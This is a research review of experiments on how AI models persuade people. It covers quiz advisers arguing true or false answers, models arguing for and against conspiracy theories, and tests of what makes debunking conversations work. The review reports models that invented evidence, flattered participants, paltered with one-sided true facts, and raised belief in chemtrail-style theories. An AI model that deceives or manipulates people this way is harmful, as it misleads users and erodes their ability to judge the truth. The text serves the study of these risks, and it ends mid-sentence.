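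Before each task, participants also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. From these replies, Biswas and colleagues worked out how many earlier answers each person's opinion was worth. Call this number S, and call the person's starting estimate p. If the AI then gets k of n answers right, Bayes' rule prescribes a new estimate of:

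(S × p + k) / (S + n)

Suppose a person starts at 70% with an S of 10 and then sees one wrong answer. Their estimate should fall to 7/11, or about 64%. Participants moved in the right direction but on average only about half as far as they should have, so this person would stop at about 67%. The ratio of actual to expected movement was 0.52 in the main analysis and between 0.47 and 0.49 with other estimates of S.

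Participants also carried their estimates of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks had little in common and the AI's accuracy differed between them. Once the researchers accounted for this estimate, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference. Someone who finds a chatbot good at one kind of question may therefore trust it too much on another. This matters because people let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate.

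In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same researchers reanalysed their data and found that the average of one half came from mixing rounds with no change and rounds with nearly the full Bayesian change, rather than from everyone learning slowly. Participants kept their estimate in 67.3% of rounds. When only the other rounds were counted, the ratio of the actual change to the Bayesian one rose from 0.494 to 0.949.

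This does not mean that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention, because picking out the rounds in which an estimate moved leaves out small changes that people did not bother to report. Someone whose estimate had slipped from 70% to 68% might leave the slider where it was. In the data, such people look the same as those who had learned nothing, although a larger surprise did make a visible change more likely. Participants who never moved the slider began about as far from the AI's true accuracy as the others (29.5 points, compared with 30.5) but ended further away (29.5, compared with 21.1).

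### Telling true answers from false ones

The students in Experiment 1 showed no truth discrimination on a question they were unsure about, but people did better in other parts of the same research. Jones and colleagues pooled the disagreements in which the adviser's record did not indicate whether its current answer was true. These came from the first conversation in every experiment and the final one in Experiments 1, 2 and 4. The table gives the uptake rates and the truth discrimination and average pull calculated from them.

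| Conversations | Average confidence beforehand | T | F | Truth discrimination | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first | 90% | 82% | 60% | 22 points | 71% |
| AI, final | 47% | 81% | 78% | 3 points | 79.5% |
| AI, first and final | 65% | 81% | 71% | 10 points | 76% |
| Of these, GPT-5, final | 90% | 78% | 63% | 15 points | 70.5% |
| Human adviser, final | 89% | 65% | 33% | 32 points | 49% |

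Truth discrimination rises with people's initial confidence. In a statistical model fitted to the 677 disagreements with AI advisers, it is about 1 point for someone who begins 50% confident and about 17 points for someone who begins 90% confident.

Nearly all of this change comes from people who were initially right. As their confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance that they give up their right answer falls from 82% to 60%. For people who were initially wrong, the predicted chance of accepting the correction falls only from 83% to 77%. Confidence seems to protect right beliefs more than wrong ones, perhaps because people who are confidently right more often know something that contradicts the adviser's case. But participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and people probably tend to consult a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when this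 protection is weakest.

Without a conversation, prior knowledge does not seem to be enough for people to tell right advice from wrong. In the no-feedback part of Experiment 3, participants who disagreed with the adviser during the first four conversations adopted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48%. With only hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Hearing the arguments more than doubled the average adoption rate, from 28.5% to 64.5%, but it also changed the gap between true and false answers from −7 points to 33. However, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, so the first question gives a cleaner comparison, and there the conversations produced a gap of only 6 points.

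Human advisers were less persuasive than GPT-5. People also seemed better at telling the human advisers' true answers from their false ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people are bad at defending claims they do not believe. When human advisers had to argue for a false answer in the final conversation, they succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen that answer and 26% of the time if they had not.

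AI advisers sometimes gave up on a false answer too, conceding in 8% of the conversations in which they defended one. They conceded in only one of the 1,467 conversations in which they defended the truth. Almost half of the concessions concerned the sourdough starter, where GPT-4.5 had to maintain that a jar full on day 10 was half full on day 5. Excluding the conversations that ended in a concession lowers the pooled truth discrimination from 10 points to 8, which just misses statistical significance, and makes its dependence on confidence slightly stronger. This may overcorrect, since some advisers may have conceded because the participant argued well.

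Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer was also the one the model would have given by default. The AI advisers' advantage may therefore have come from arguing for their default answer rather than for the truth. If so, the advantage would disappear, or even reverse, on questions where the default is wrong. Results from human advisers are some evidence against this explanation, because they defended true answers about as well when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%). A proper test for AI models would need questions they reliably get wrong by default.

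The advantage also varied between questions. The repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, but advisers found it easier to persuade people that it does not. On that question, people seem to have responded to how plausible the answer sounded.

### Conviction, flattery and the AI label

Liu and colleagues looked for features of Claude's messages that might explain its lead over the human persuaders. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. It also used fewer hedges such as "maybe" and more maximizers (words at the top of a scale, such as "absolutely" and "totally"). When the researchers analysed these features together with emotional tone and weaker intensifiers such as "really", only maximizers accounted for a significant part of Claude's lead, about 1.4 points out of roughly 8.

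This is modest evidence that expressed conviction persuades people. The researchers counted words without regard to context and did not vary the wording at random, so what persuaded people may be some other feature of Claude's style that occurs alongside maximizers. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

Jones and colleagues found a similar association with flattery. The odds that an AI adviser would persuade a participant were about 2.5 times as high when its first message complimented the participant's reasoning. This held after the researchers controlled for how the participant opened the conversation, but again they did not assign flattery at random. Flattery can't be essential either, because GPT-5 was still highly persuasive while flattering people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Participants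 who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were not.

An adviser can sound certain or compliment the user whether its answer is right or wrong. If these techniques work, they should therefore mostly increase average pull.

Believing that the adviser was an AI seems to have mattered less here than in the face task. About half of Liu and colleagues' quiz takers who had a human persuader thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied no more than the rest. Experiment 4 had a similar result. But participants in these studies formed their own beliefs about who they were talking to, so the comparison is weaker evidence than one with randomly assigned labels. The longer exchange also gave them much more information than a label would.

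### How far the design inflates the pull

In persuasion studies, people typically move by about 5 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, confidence moved toward the adviser's answer by as much as 48 points in some groups. Several features of the design help explain the difference.

One possible explanation is the choice of questions on which people had little confidence. This clearly raised the success rates in Experiments 1 and 2, where the chance formula alone predicts about 40% switching. It cannot explain the results of Experiment 3, where people began 95% confident in a right answer and the formula predicts less than 3% switching. Without feedback, they still gave up that answer in 44% of conversations. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 had an average pull of 70.5% even though people began about 90% confident.

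The adviser also disagreed with every participant on the final question, so participants had more room to move than in studies where many people already agree with the model. In the earlier conversations without feedback, where the adviser agreed half of the time, the average shift was 23 points. How often the adviser disagrees affects comparisons with other research but not the uptake rates, which count only disagreements.

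Liu and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, while Jones and colleagues did not. Claude's estimated average pull was 47% in the paid quiz, well below the 76% in the pooled conversations, but the quiz was also much easier, so payment may not explain the difference. Paid quiz takers still ended up with Claude's wrong answers almost half of the time.

The instruction to deceive is harder to assess because it could bias the results either way. It let AI advisers invent evidence, and they made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, compared with 7% when they defended a true one. An honestly mistaken model might invent less and persuade fewer people. But it might also defend its answer more fluently than an assigned falsehood, although newer models seem to handle assigned falsehoods better. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, while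 GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended falsehoods on the same questions, and both models have since been overtaken.

Ordinary chatbots also differ from these advisers in how often they are right, which changes q. Suppose people responded to an ordinary chatbot as they did in the pooled conversations, with T at 81% and F at 71%. Their accuracy would improve if the model was right in more than about 47% of disagreements. If it was right in 90%, they would gain a net 66 or so right answers per 100 disagreements, about 61 from average pull and 5 from truth discrimination. If it was right in only 30%, they would lose a net 25 or so right answers per 100 disagreements.

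## The same model arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Many people have settled opinions about events like the Kennedy assassination, but experiments since 2024 have found that conversations with an AI model can lastingly reduce belief in conspiracy theories, apparently because the model supplies relevant facts. In that research the model argued against the theory, so people who accepted whatever it told them would have moved in the same direction as people who weighed the evidence. Costello and colleagues instead had the same model argue for the theory with some participants and against it with others, assigned at random.

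Four experiments involved 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to persuade them either that the theory was true or that it was false. After the discussion, they rated their belief again. The first three experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the fourth used newer models from four companies.

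One participant was 49% confident that the government uses "chemtrails", supposed chemical trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued for the theory and made up evidence. By the end, the participant was 99% confident and calling for people to stand up to those in power. Most participants moved much less.

### Why the participants were undecided

The researchers studied undecided people, who could move in either direction, so they could randomly assign both stances within one group. Participants in Study 1 started at an average of 55, which left them room to rise 45 points or fall 55. If the researchers had instead tried to talk believers out of their theories and sceptics into them, a larger shift in one group might have been due to the people rather than the arguments, because believers and sceptics differ in many psychological traits.

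Jones and colleagues found that people distinguished true answers from false ones mainly when they were already confident, so a study that chooses undecided people may miss an ability that more committed people have.

Costello and colleagues did not include a group that had no persuasive conversation, because in earlier experiments of this kind, people who talked with an AI about something unrelated had barely changed their beliefs. Without such a group, the experiments measure the model's average pull more reliably than any advantage for the truth. Suppose that thinking about the theory and rating it twice would raise everyone's belief by 2 points. The gap between the two groups would stay the same, because both would rise equally. But the model's true effect would be 2 points smaller than it looked when it argued for the theory and 2 points larger when it argued against, so the difference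 between the sizes of the two effects would change by 4 points.

### Similar averages in both directions

Study 1 used a variant of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard model. In both, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence whichever side it argued. Study 3 also used the standard model, but with instructions to make only accurate claims.

Participants rated their belief on a scale, so these experiments have no uptake rates, but the same calculations work with points on the scale. Because nearly all of the theories were false, the average fall in belief replaces uptake of true answers (T), and the average rise replaces uptake of false ones (F).

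| GPT-4o variant | Participants | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | Average pull | Truth discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | −1.5 |
| Study 2: standard | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Study 3: told to be accurate | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 |

Truth discrimination was close to zero in the first two studies. The 95% confidence interval for Study 1 runs from −4.0 to 1.0 points, so any average advantage for the truth was probably small. The interval for Study 2 runs from −1.7 to 3.6, so the advantage there could have been a little larger.

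The standard model's safeguards made almost no difference. When instructed to promote the theory, it tried to do so in 97% of conversations, the same share as the variant without safeguards.

In Study 1, the model's arguments for one conspiracy theory also slightly raised participants' belief in theories they had not discussed with it, and its arguments against one lowered that belief. This analysis was unplanned, but it suggests that people were changing their minds about more than a single claim.

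### Who moved a long way

Equal averages can hide different patterns of change. In Study 1, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points toward GPT-4o's position when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Small shifts were more common among those who heard the case for the theory. The model persuaded many of them that the theory might be partly true, while its case against the theory led a smaller number to abandon their belief almost completely.

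Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may therefore have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But part of the difference may come from the scale, since nobody who starts above 60 can rise by 40 points and nobody who starts below 40 can fall by 40. The published effect sizes imply that starting beliefs averaged 55, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 11 points. If they followed a bell curve, about a third of participants had no room for a 40-point rise, while only about a tenth had no room for a 40-point fall. If everyone with enough room had been equally likely to move that far, the 16% who fell would correspond to about 12% who rose. Only 7% did, so room on the scale probably explains some but not all of the difference. The same pattern appeared in Study 4.

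Large shifts matter because they are most likely to change what a person thinks is true. A person whose belief in a theory drops from 55 to 10 has given it up, while a rise from 55 to 68 means they have become more suspicious.

### A better impression from the misleading model

Participants in Study 1 thought more highly of the model when it argued for the conspiracy theory. They rated its arguments at 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.84 when it argued against. They also reported learning more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a scale from 1 to 10) and found the model more collaborative, but not more biased. Ratings of the standard model in Study 2 followed a similar pattern.

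Trust in generative AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people sensed that a model was misleading them and trusted it less.

One explanation is that participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the model was challenging their judgement when it argued against the theory and supporting their judgement when it argued in favour. The case for a conspiracy theory may also contain more surprises than the official account, which most people have heard before.

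In the pooled data from all four studies, people who trusted AI more at the outset moved further on average in either direction, as expected if people use trust as a reason to accept the model's claims. Frequent AI users moved less. Political views, religiosity and age showed no reliable link with how far people moved. These are all correlations, and no participant had a second persuasive conversation that would show whether the extra trust made them easier to mislead later.

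### Telling the model to be accurate

In Study 3, the researchers instructed the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", even when arguing for a false theory. When it argued for a theory, the model raised belief by 4.6 points on average, compared with 11.9 for the standard model. The effect of arguing against a theory stayed about the same. The researchers did not preregister this study separately.

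To check whether the model had followed its instructions, the researchers used one AI model to pick out the factual claims in each conversation and another, with access to web search, to rate each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). They counted a claim as false if it scored below 40. Across the three studies, they checked 95,707 claims, about 35 per conversation.

| GPT-4o variant | Average accuracy, arguing for | False claims, arguing for | Average accuracy, arguing against | False claims, arguing against |
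|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed | 65.0 | 26.5% | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Study 2: standard | 67.5 | 22.8% | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Study 3: told to be accurate | 85.6 | 5.9% | 89.9 | 4.0% |

An automated checker may mark down a sound claim because it supports a conclusion that most websites reject. This could exaggerate the gap between the two sides, but it would not explain why the same checker found far fewer false claims once the model was told to be accurate.

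The model's arguments against the theories were more accurate in Study 2 than in Study 1, but not noticeably more persuasive. Participants apparently did not penalise the model for its made-up claims, which would have been hard to spot during a conversation. Nothing had made participants better at checking what the model wrote, so the accuracy instruction must have worked by changing the writing itself.

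Two changes seem to have mattered. First, the model promoted the theory in only 85% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In many of the others, it began laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points where the model did as instructed:

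(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

The case for the theory was also weaker when the model did make it. The effect shrank by 7.3 points between Study 2 and Study 3, with about 4 points coming from weaker persuasion and about 3 from the model's failure to promote the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to that failure, but by this estimate weaker persuasion contributed at least as much.

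The model would not promote some theories, and these may have been the hardest to defend. Dropping them from only one side would make the comparison unfair. For each conversation, the researchers therefore generated the model's opening reply under the opposite instruction, and they kept only the 740 conversations in which it would have argued either side. Arguing against the theory still moved people about 3 points further than arguing for it, but the confidence interval ran from almost zero to 6 points, and this analysis was exploratory.

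A model free to invent evidence could argue for a false theory as convincingly as against it. When the model had to stay close to the facts, they supported one side better than the other, and participants' beliefs moved accordingly. This difference came from the constraint on the model. If participants had been able to tell true claims from false ones themselves, the difference should have appeared in the first two studies too.

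The constraint was still far from complete, because accurate claims could also strengthen belief in the theories. Even in Studies 1 and 2, most of the claims the model made for the theories were accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A model can list real oddities in an official account and leave out their ordinary explanations, and a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find little to correct. An accuracy instruction is also limited by what the model knows. In Nature Asia (2025), two researchers commenting on a study of political persuasion warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

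### Four newer models

Each of the 1,272 participants in Study 4 talked with one of four leading models of the time. The researchers left the models' safeguards in place but again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when instructed | False claims when promoting | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
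| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 acted as if it were under a strong accuracy constraint, although the researchers had not given it one. When it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, so participants ended up believing the theory less.

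The other three models were much more persuasive than GPT-4o. When they argued against the theories, belief fell by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini. Truth discrimination ranged from about −6 points for Claude to 9 for Gemini. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three when promoting theories, yet it raised belief the most. Making more false claims therefore did not guarantee greater persuasion, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

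Participants in this study also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though the researchers did not ask them to publish anything. Among those who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. The case for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would post in its favour by about 9 points, which fell just short of statistical significance, and Gemini's increase of 4 points was well within the range of chance.

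Participants were thus more careful about what they would post than about what they came to believe. The difference remained among people whose private belief had not moved toward the model's side, so changed minds do not fully explain it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people fear that sharing something false will harm their reputations. But posting against a conspiracy theory is usually socially safer, even in the rare case where the theory is true. Participants may have chosen posts that were respectable rather than accurate, and tests using these theories cannot distinguish the two.

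### Correcting an induced belief

The researchers could not ethically leave people with beliefs that an AI had talked them into. After the final ratings, they told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the model had misled them. A new conversation then rebutted the model's false claims one by one. In Study 1, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% confident in the chemtrails theory finished at 10%.

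This is a better result than research on misinformation would suggest. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the usual experiment, in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire and later read that this was wrong. The correction makes people rely less on the false cause, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read about it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews evidence that corrections work better when they replace the false explanation with another one. The chemtrails correction did this by explaining that the trails people see are contrails, made of condensed water.

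However, a return to the starting level is an easier standard than the one used in that research. Participants began the study undecided about a theory that was almost certainly false, so a good account of the evidence should have left them well below where they started. In Study 1, people who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about 6 points lower than those the model first misled and then corrected. In Study 2, the difference was about 10 points. The false case may have had a lasting effect. Or the correction may have been a weaker treatment, since it concentrated on the model's false claims and participants could end it after a single message.

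The correction also came immediately, addressed the claims the person had just read, and began by revealing the deception. Someone misled by a chatbot outside the experiment would rarely get any of this. The experiment shows that people can give up a belief soon after getting it from an AI, but it cannot show how long the belief would have lasted without the correction.

### Only false theories

The researchers used conspiracy theories as stand-ins for false claims. This was mostly accurate, as their automated check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true. But it meant that the true side nearly always contradicted a suspicion the participant found plausible. If people are more receptive to a model that encourages their suspicions, that receptiveness could have cancelled out a real preference for better evidence and made the two averages equal by coincidence.

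An experiment could check this by having the model argue for and against a true conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Nixon's White House covered up its part in the Watergate break-in, with participants too young to know the story. If people moved further toward the true claim than away from it, but equally far in both directions on false theories, then receptiveness to conspiracies would have been hiding some ability to tell true claims from false ones. The experiment would also test the accuracy instruction. In Study 3, a model that treated every conspiracy theory as false would have produced much the same results as one that followed the evidence, but it would get Watergate wrong.

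As with Jones and colleagues' questions, the models would usually have taken the true side by default. GPT-4o moved toward it when told to be accurate, and GPT-5.2 took it even when told not to. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In the first two studies, people moved about as far away from the model's likely default as toward it, so being the default did not make an answer more persuasive. But those models had instructions to persuade, and an ordinary chatbot's answers could move people by a quite different amount.

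A model can also argue against a conspiracy theory before anyone has much evidence about it. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 people who suspected a conspiracy behind the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The conversations took place 3 to 11 days after the shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Some participants talked with a model instructed to reduce their belief, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

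The persuasive conversations lowered belief in the participant's own theory by 7 points more than the unrelated ones and by almost 6 points more than the list. The model used less evidence and argument than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution while so little was known, asked questions to prompt reflection, and advised people to rely on credible sources. This advice is sensible for someone who has jumped to a conclusion, but the model could also have given it if there had been a plot, and it would probably still have lowered people's belief in their theory.

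## Taking the facts out of a debunking conversation

A model arguing against an older conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, can draw on decades of evidence. To test whether this evidence is what changes people's minds, researchers have instructed a model to leave it out.

The test builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024), which asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Two months after the first experiment, participants' belief was still about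 the same as just after the conversation. Many researchers had expected evidence to have little effect on such beliefs, because they thought people held them to satisfy psychological needs, such as a sense of control.

Those figures come from the original article, which the researchers have since corrected. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. They report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*,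 the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### Four explanations for the effect

The 2024 study compared a whole package with an unrelated chat, so it could not show which part of the package mattered. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, set out several possibilities:

- Evidence: the model knows a great deal about almost any theory, so it can answer the particular reasons a person gives.
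- Deference: participants read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", and may have accepted its verdict as that of an impartial authority.
- Conversation: a long, polite, private exchange may make people less defensive, or simply wear down their objections.
- Measurement: participants explained their evidence before they first rated their belief, which may have affected that rating. The statement they rated also often included this evidence. Someone who learned that one detail was wrong might have lowered their rating while still believing the theory.

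The researchers then removed or changed one feature at a time. If the effect shrinks without a feature, that feature was contributing to it. If the effect stays the same, it doesn't depend on that feature, though the feature might still matter elsewhere. For example, people might defer to a neutral-seeming AI only when it gives no evidence. Removing the appearance of neutrality from a conversation full of evidence wouldn't show this.

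### Eight versions of the conversation

Study 1 included 1,290 American adults who had rated their belief in a theory at 50 or higher, with an average of about 82. Each discussed the theory with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the experiment. The last column of the table shows how many of those who began above the midpoint ended below it.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief | Ended below the midpoint |
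|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: the model argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points | 16.5% |
| Inform only | They told the model to inform people about the evidence, without asking it to persuade them | 11.6 points | 17.5% |
| Short | They told the model to be as brief as possible | 13.8 points | 19.5% |
| Disclosed aim | They told participants that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 points | 14.8% |
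| Debate | They described the exchange to participants as a debate | 11.9 points | 15.0% |
| General statement | They left participants' evidence out of the statement to be rated | 13.3 points | 19.0% |
| Early rating | They asked for the first rating before participants elaborated on their evidence | 10.3 points | 20.3% |
| No facts | They told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points | 5.7% |

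Only the no-facts version differed reliably from the standard one. But the other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect. The appearance of neutrality, for instance, might account for a couple of points without the experiment detecting it. For each of the other six variants, the researchers estimate at least a 97% chance that it preserved half of the effect or more.

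Of the eight versions, the inform-only one is closest to asking an ordinary chatbot about a theory. The model was told to describe the main evidence and explain why each claim was true or false, and it changed people's beliefs as much as the model told to persuade them. A model may therefore shift people toward its usual account of a conspiracy theory even when it hasn't been told to change anyone's mind.

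Study 2 tested the conversation itself, using GPT-5.2 and 903 people. Belief fell by 14.6 points among those who had the standard conversation, by 11.8 among those who read a single message tailored to their reasons, and by 1.4 in a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. People who give an extreme rating often give a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has changed their mind, but the control group's small drop shows that this could explain only a small part of the effect.

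The single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. If the full conversation did have an advantage, it may have come from the additional factual claims (about 44, compared with 19 in the single message) rather than the social side of the exchange.

### A verdict without evidence

The no-facts version was the main test of deference. GPT-4 was told to make clear that it believed the theory was false, but to avoid "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and other reason-based persuasion. Belief fell by about 7 points less than in the standard version (95% interval roughly 3 to 11 points). If people had merely been deferring to the AI's verdict, the two versions should have worked about equally well. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the no-facts conversations were longer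 than those in the short version.

What remained was still a statistically significant fall of 3.8 points, or 35% of the standard effect. Study 1 had no control group, but if belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as it did in Study 2's unrelated chats, the share drops to about a quarter:

(3.8 − 1.4) / (10.9 − 1.4) ≈ 0.25

Neither figure is precise. The interval around the 35% runs from 1% to 72%, so people may have deferred hardly at all or quite a lot.

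Some of the remaining effect probably came from arguments that the model used despite its instructions. For example, one participant believed that an ancient group secretly controls society. The model compared how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret with how hard it would be to keep enormous secrets around the world for centuries. This comparison is a reason to doubt the theory, and the participant's belief fell from 75 to 50.

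The no-facts version may also have underestimated deference, because the model was often unconvincing as an authority. Told to avoid reasons, it used stories and metaphors, such as telling one believer in the Illuminati that the world was more like a potluck dinner with thousands of guests than an organised plot. When participants explained their reactions afterwards, 24% of those in the no-facts version complained that the AI was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other versions. About 13% seemed to think that it agreed with them, compared with 7.5% in the other versions. People might defer more readily to an AI that said it had looked into the theory and found it false, so a version with only that message would have tested deference more fairly.

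Facts may also persuade partly by making the AI look like an expert. A participant who reads about the steel in the Twin Towers, with temperatures and the name of a government laboratory, may conclude that the AI knows its subject and accept its verdict without following the argument. This would still be deference, but it would disappear when the model stopped giving facts. The experiment rules out a large effect from the verdict alone, as the model delivered it, but it does not rule out this kind of deference.

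### Which evidence mattered

The no-facts instruction removed factual claims, sources and reasoning together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. To look for clues, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the model's first messages for 16 persuasive strategies, which they combined into five groups. Belief fell about 4.9 points further for each standard deviation increase in factual rebuttal, and about 3.2 points further for each standard deviation increase in citing sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change once the researchers accounted for the other strategies.

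Belief did not fall further, however, when messages made more specific factual claims. Messages in the short version had about half as many words as the standard ones and a third fewer claims, and they worked at least as well. Claims based on reasoning about the theory seemed more useful, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over 50 years. When the share of such claims was 10 percentage points higher, belief fell by about 1.5 points more. A few apt rebuttals may therefore reduce belief more than a long list of facts, but the researchers did not vary these features at random, and a theory that is easy to refute with logic may also be easier to give up for other reasons.

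### Trust in AI and the human label

The researchers also asked participants before the conversation how much they trusted AI. Across the 2,594 people in Study 2 and the two experiments from 2024, the effect of the conversation was about 2.1 points larger for each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale. The effect was 17.4 points among people one standard deviation above average in trust and 10.7 points among those one standard deviation below. Even people with minimal trust in AI moved by an estimated 7 to 14 points in the 2024 study.

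Trust therefore helped but wasn't essential. This pattern doesn't fully separate deference from a response to evidence. People who trust AI more might respond more strongly to its evidence because they accept more of it as true. For example, a participant who thinks the American flag on the Moon was waving in the wind may read that a horizontal rod held it out. The rod explains the picture only if the participant believes there was one, and during the conversation they usually have only the AI's word for it.

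If the effect depended on the apparent neutrality of machines, it should shrink when people think they are talking to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people, who all talked with GPT-4o. They labelled a random half of the conversations "AI" and the rest "expert", and also varied whether the model wrote in a more human style. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by about 5 points.

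In their comments at the end, 45% of people in the expert group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected the expert was an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief.

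As in the paid quiz, believing that the adviser was an AI seems to have mattered less than in the face task, and this time the researchers assigned the labels at random. But people also defer to experts, so equal effects for "AI" and "expert" could mean that participants deferred to neither or to both equally. Presenting the same messages as the work of an anonymous stranger would help distinguish these possibilities. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that chatbots work "despite being perceived as AI". The source can still matter when people have a specific reason for suspicion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a model less persuasive when the researchers had led them to see it as politically biased.

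### Responding to evidence and tracking the truth

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all half-believe that the moon landing was faked. Ann accepts whatever verdict the AI gives. Ben wants evidence but accepts any evidence that sounds plausible. Cara also wants evidence, and she can tell when the AI has made it up. The table shows how their belief in the theory would change.

| | AI calls the theory false, without evidence | AI gives real evidence against the theory | AI gives invented evidence for the theory |
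|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Ben | No change | Falls | Rises |
| Cara | No change | Falls | No change |

*Just the Facts* compared the first two situations, and its participants behaved much more like Ben or Cara than like Ann. Ben and Cara respond identically in both situations, so the study could not distinguish between them. Telling them apart requires the last situation. When a model argued for conspiracy theories with invented evidence, undecided people mostly reacted like Ben.

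People can track the truth through evidence only if they respond to it, so the result for the no-facts version removes one reason to doubt that participants did. Ann can't track the truth this way, though she could by deferring to a reliable AI, if she stopped when it became unreliable. Ben does respond to evidence, but his beliefs follow the truth only as long as the AI's evidence is accurate. In the 2024 study it mostly was. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

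Paltering could mislead even Cara, because a message of true but one-sided facts would contain nothing invented for her to notice.

Some participants had named theories that were at least partly true, which allows a rough check on whether their beliefs followed the facts. A web-searching AI model classified 70% of the theories in Study 1 as false or mostly false. In the standard version, belief in these theories fell by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 for all theories together, after adjustment for starting belief. If the proportion of false theories was the same in that version, belief in the rest fell by only about 5 points:

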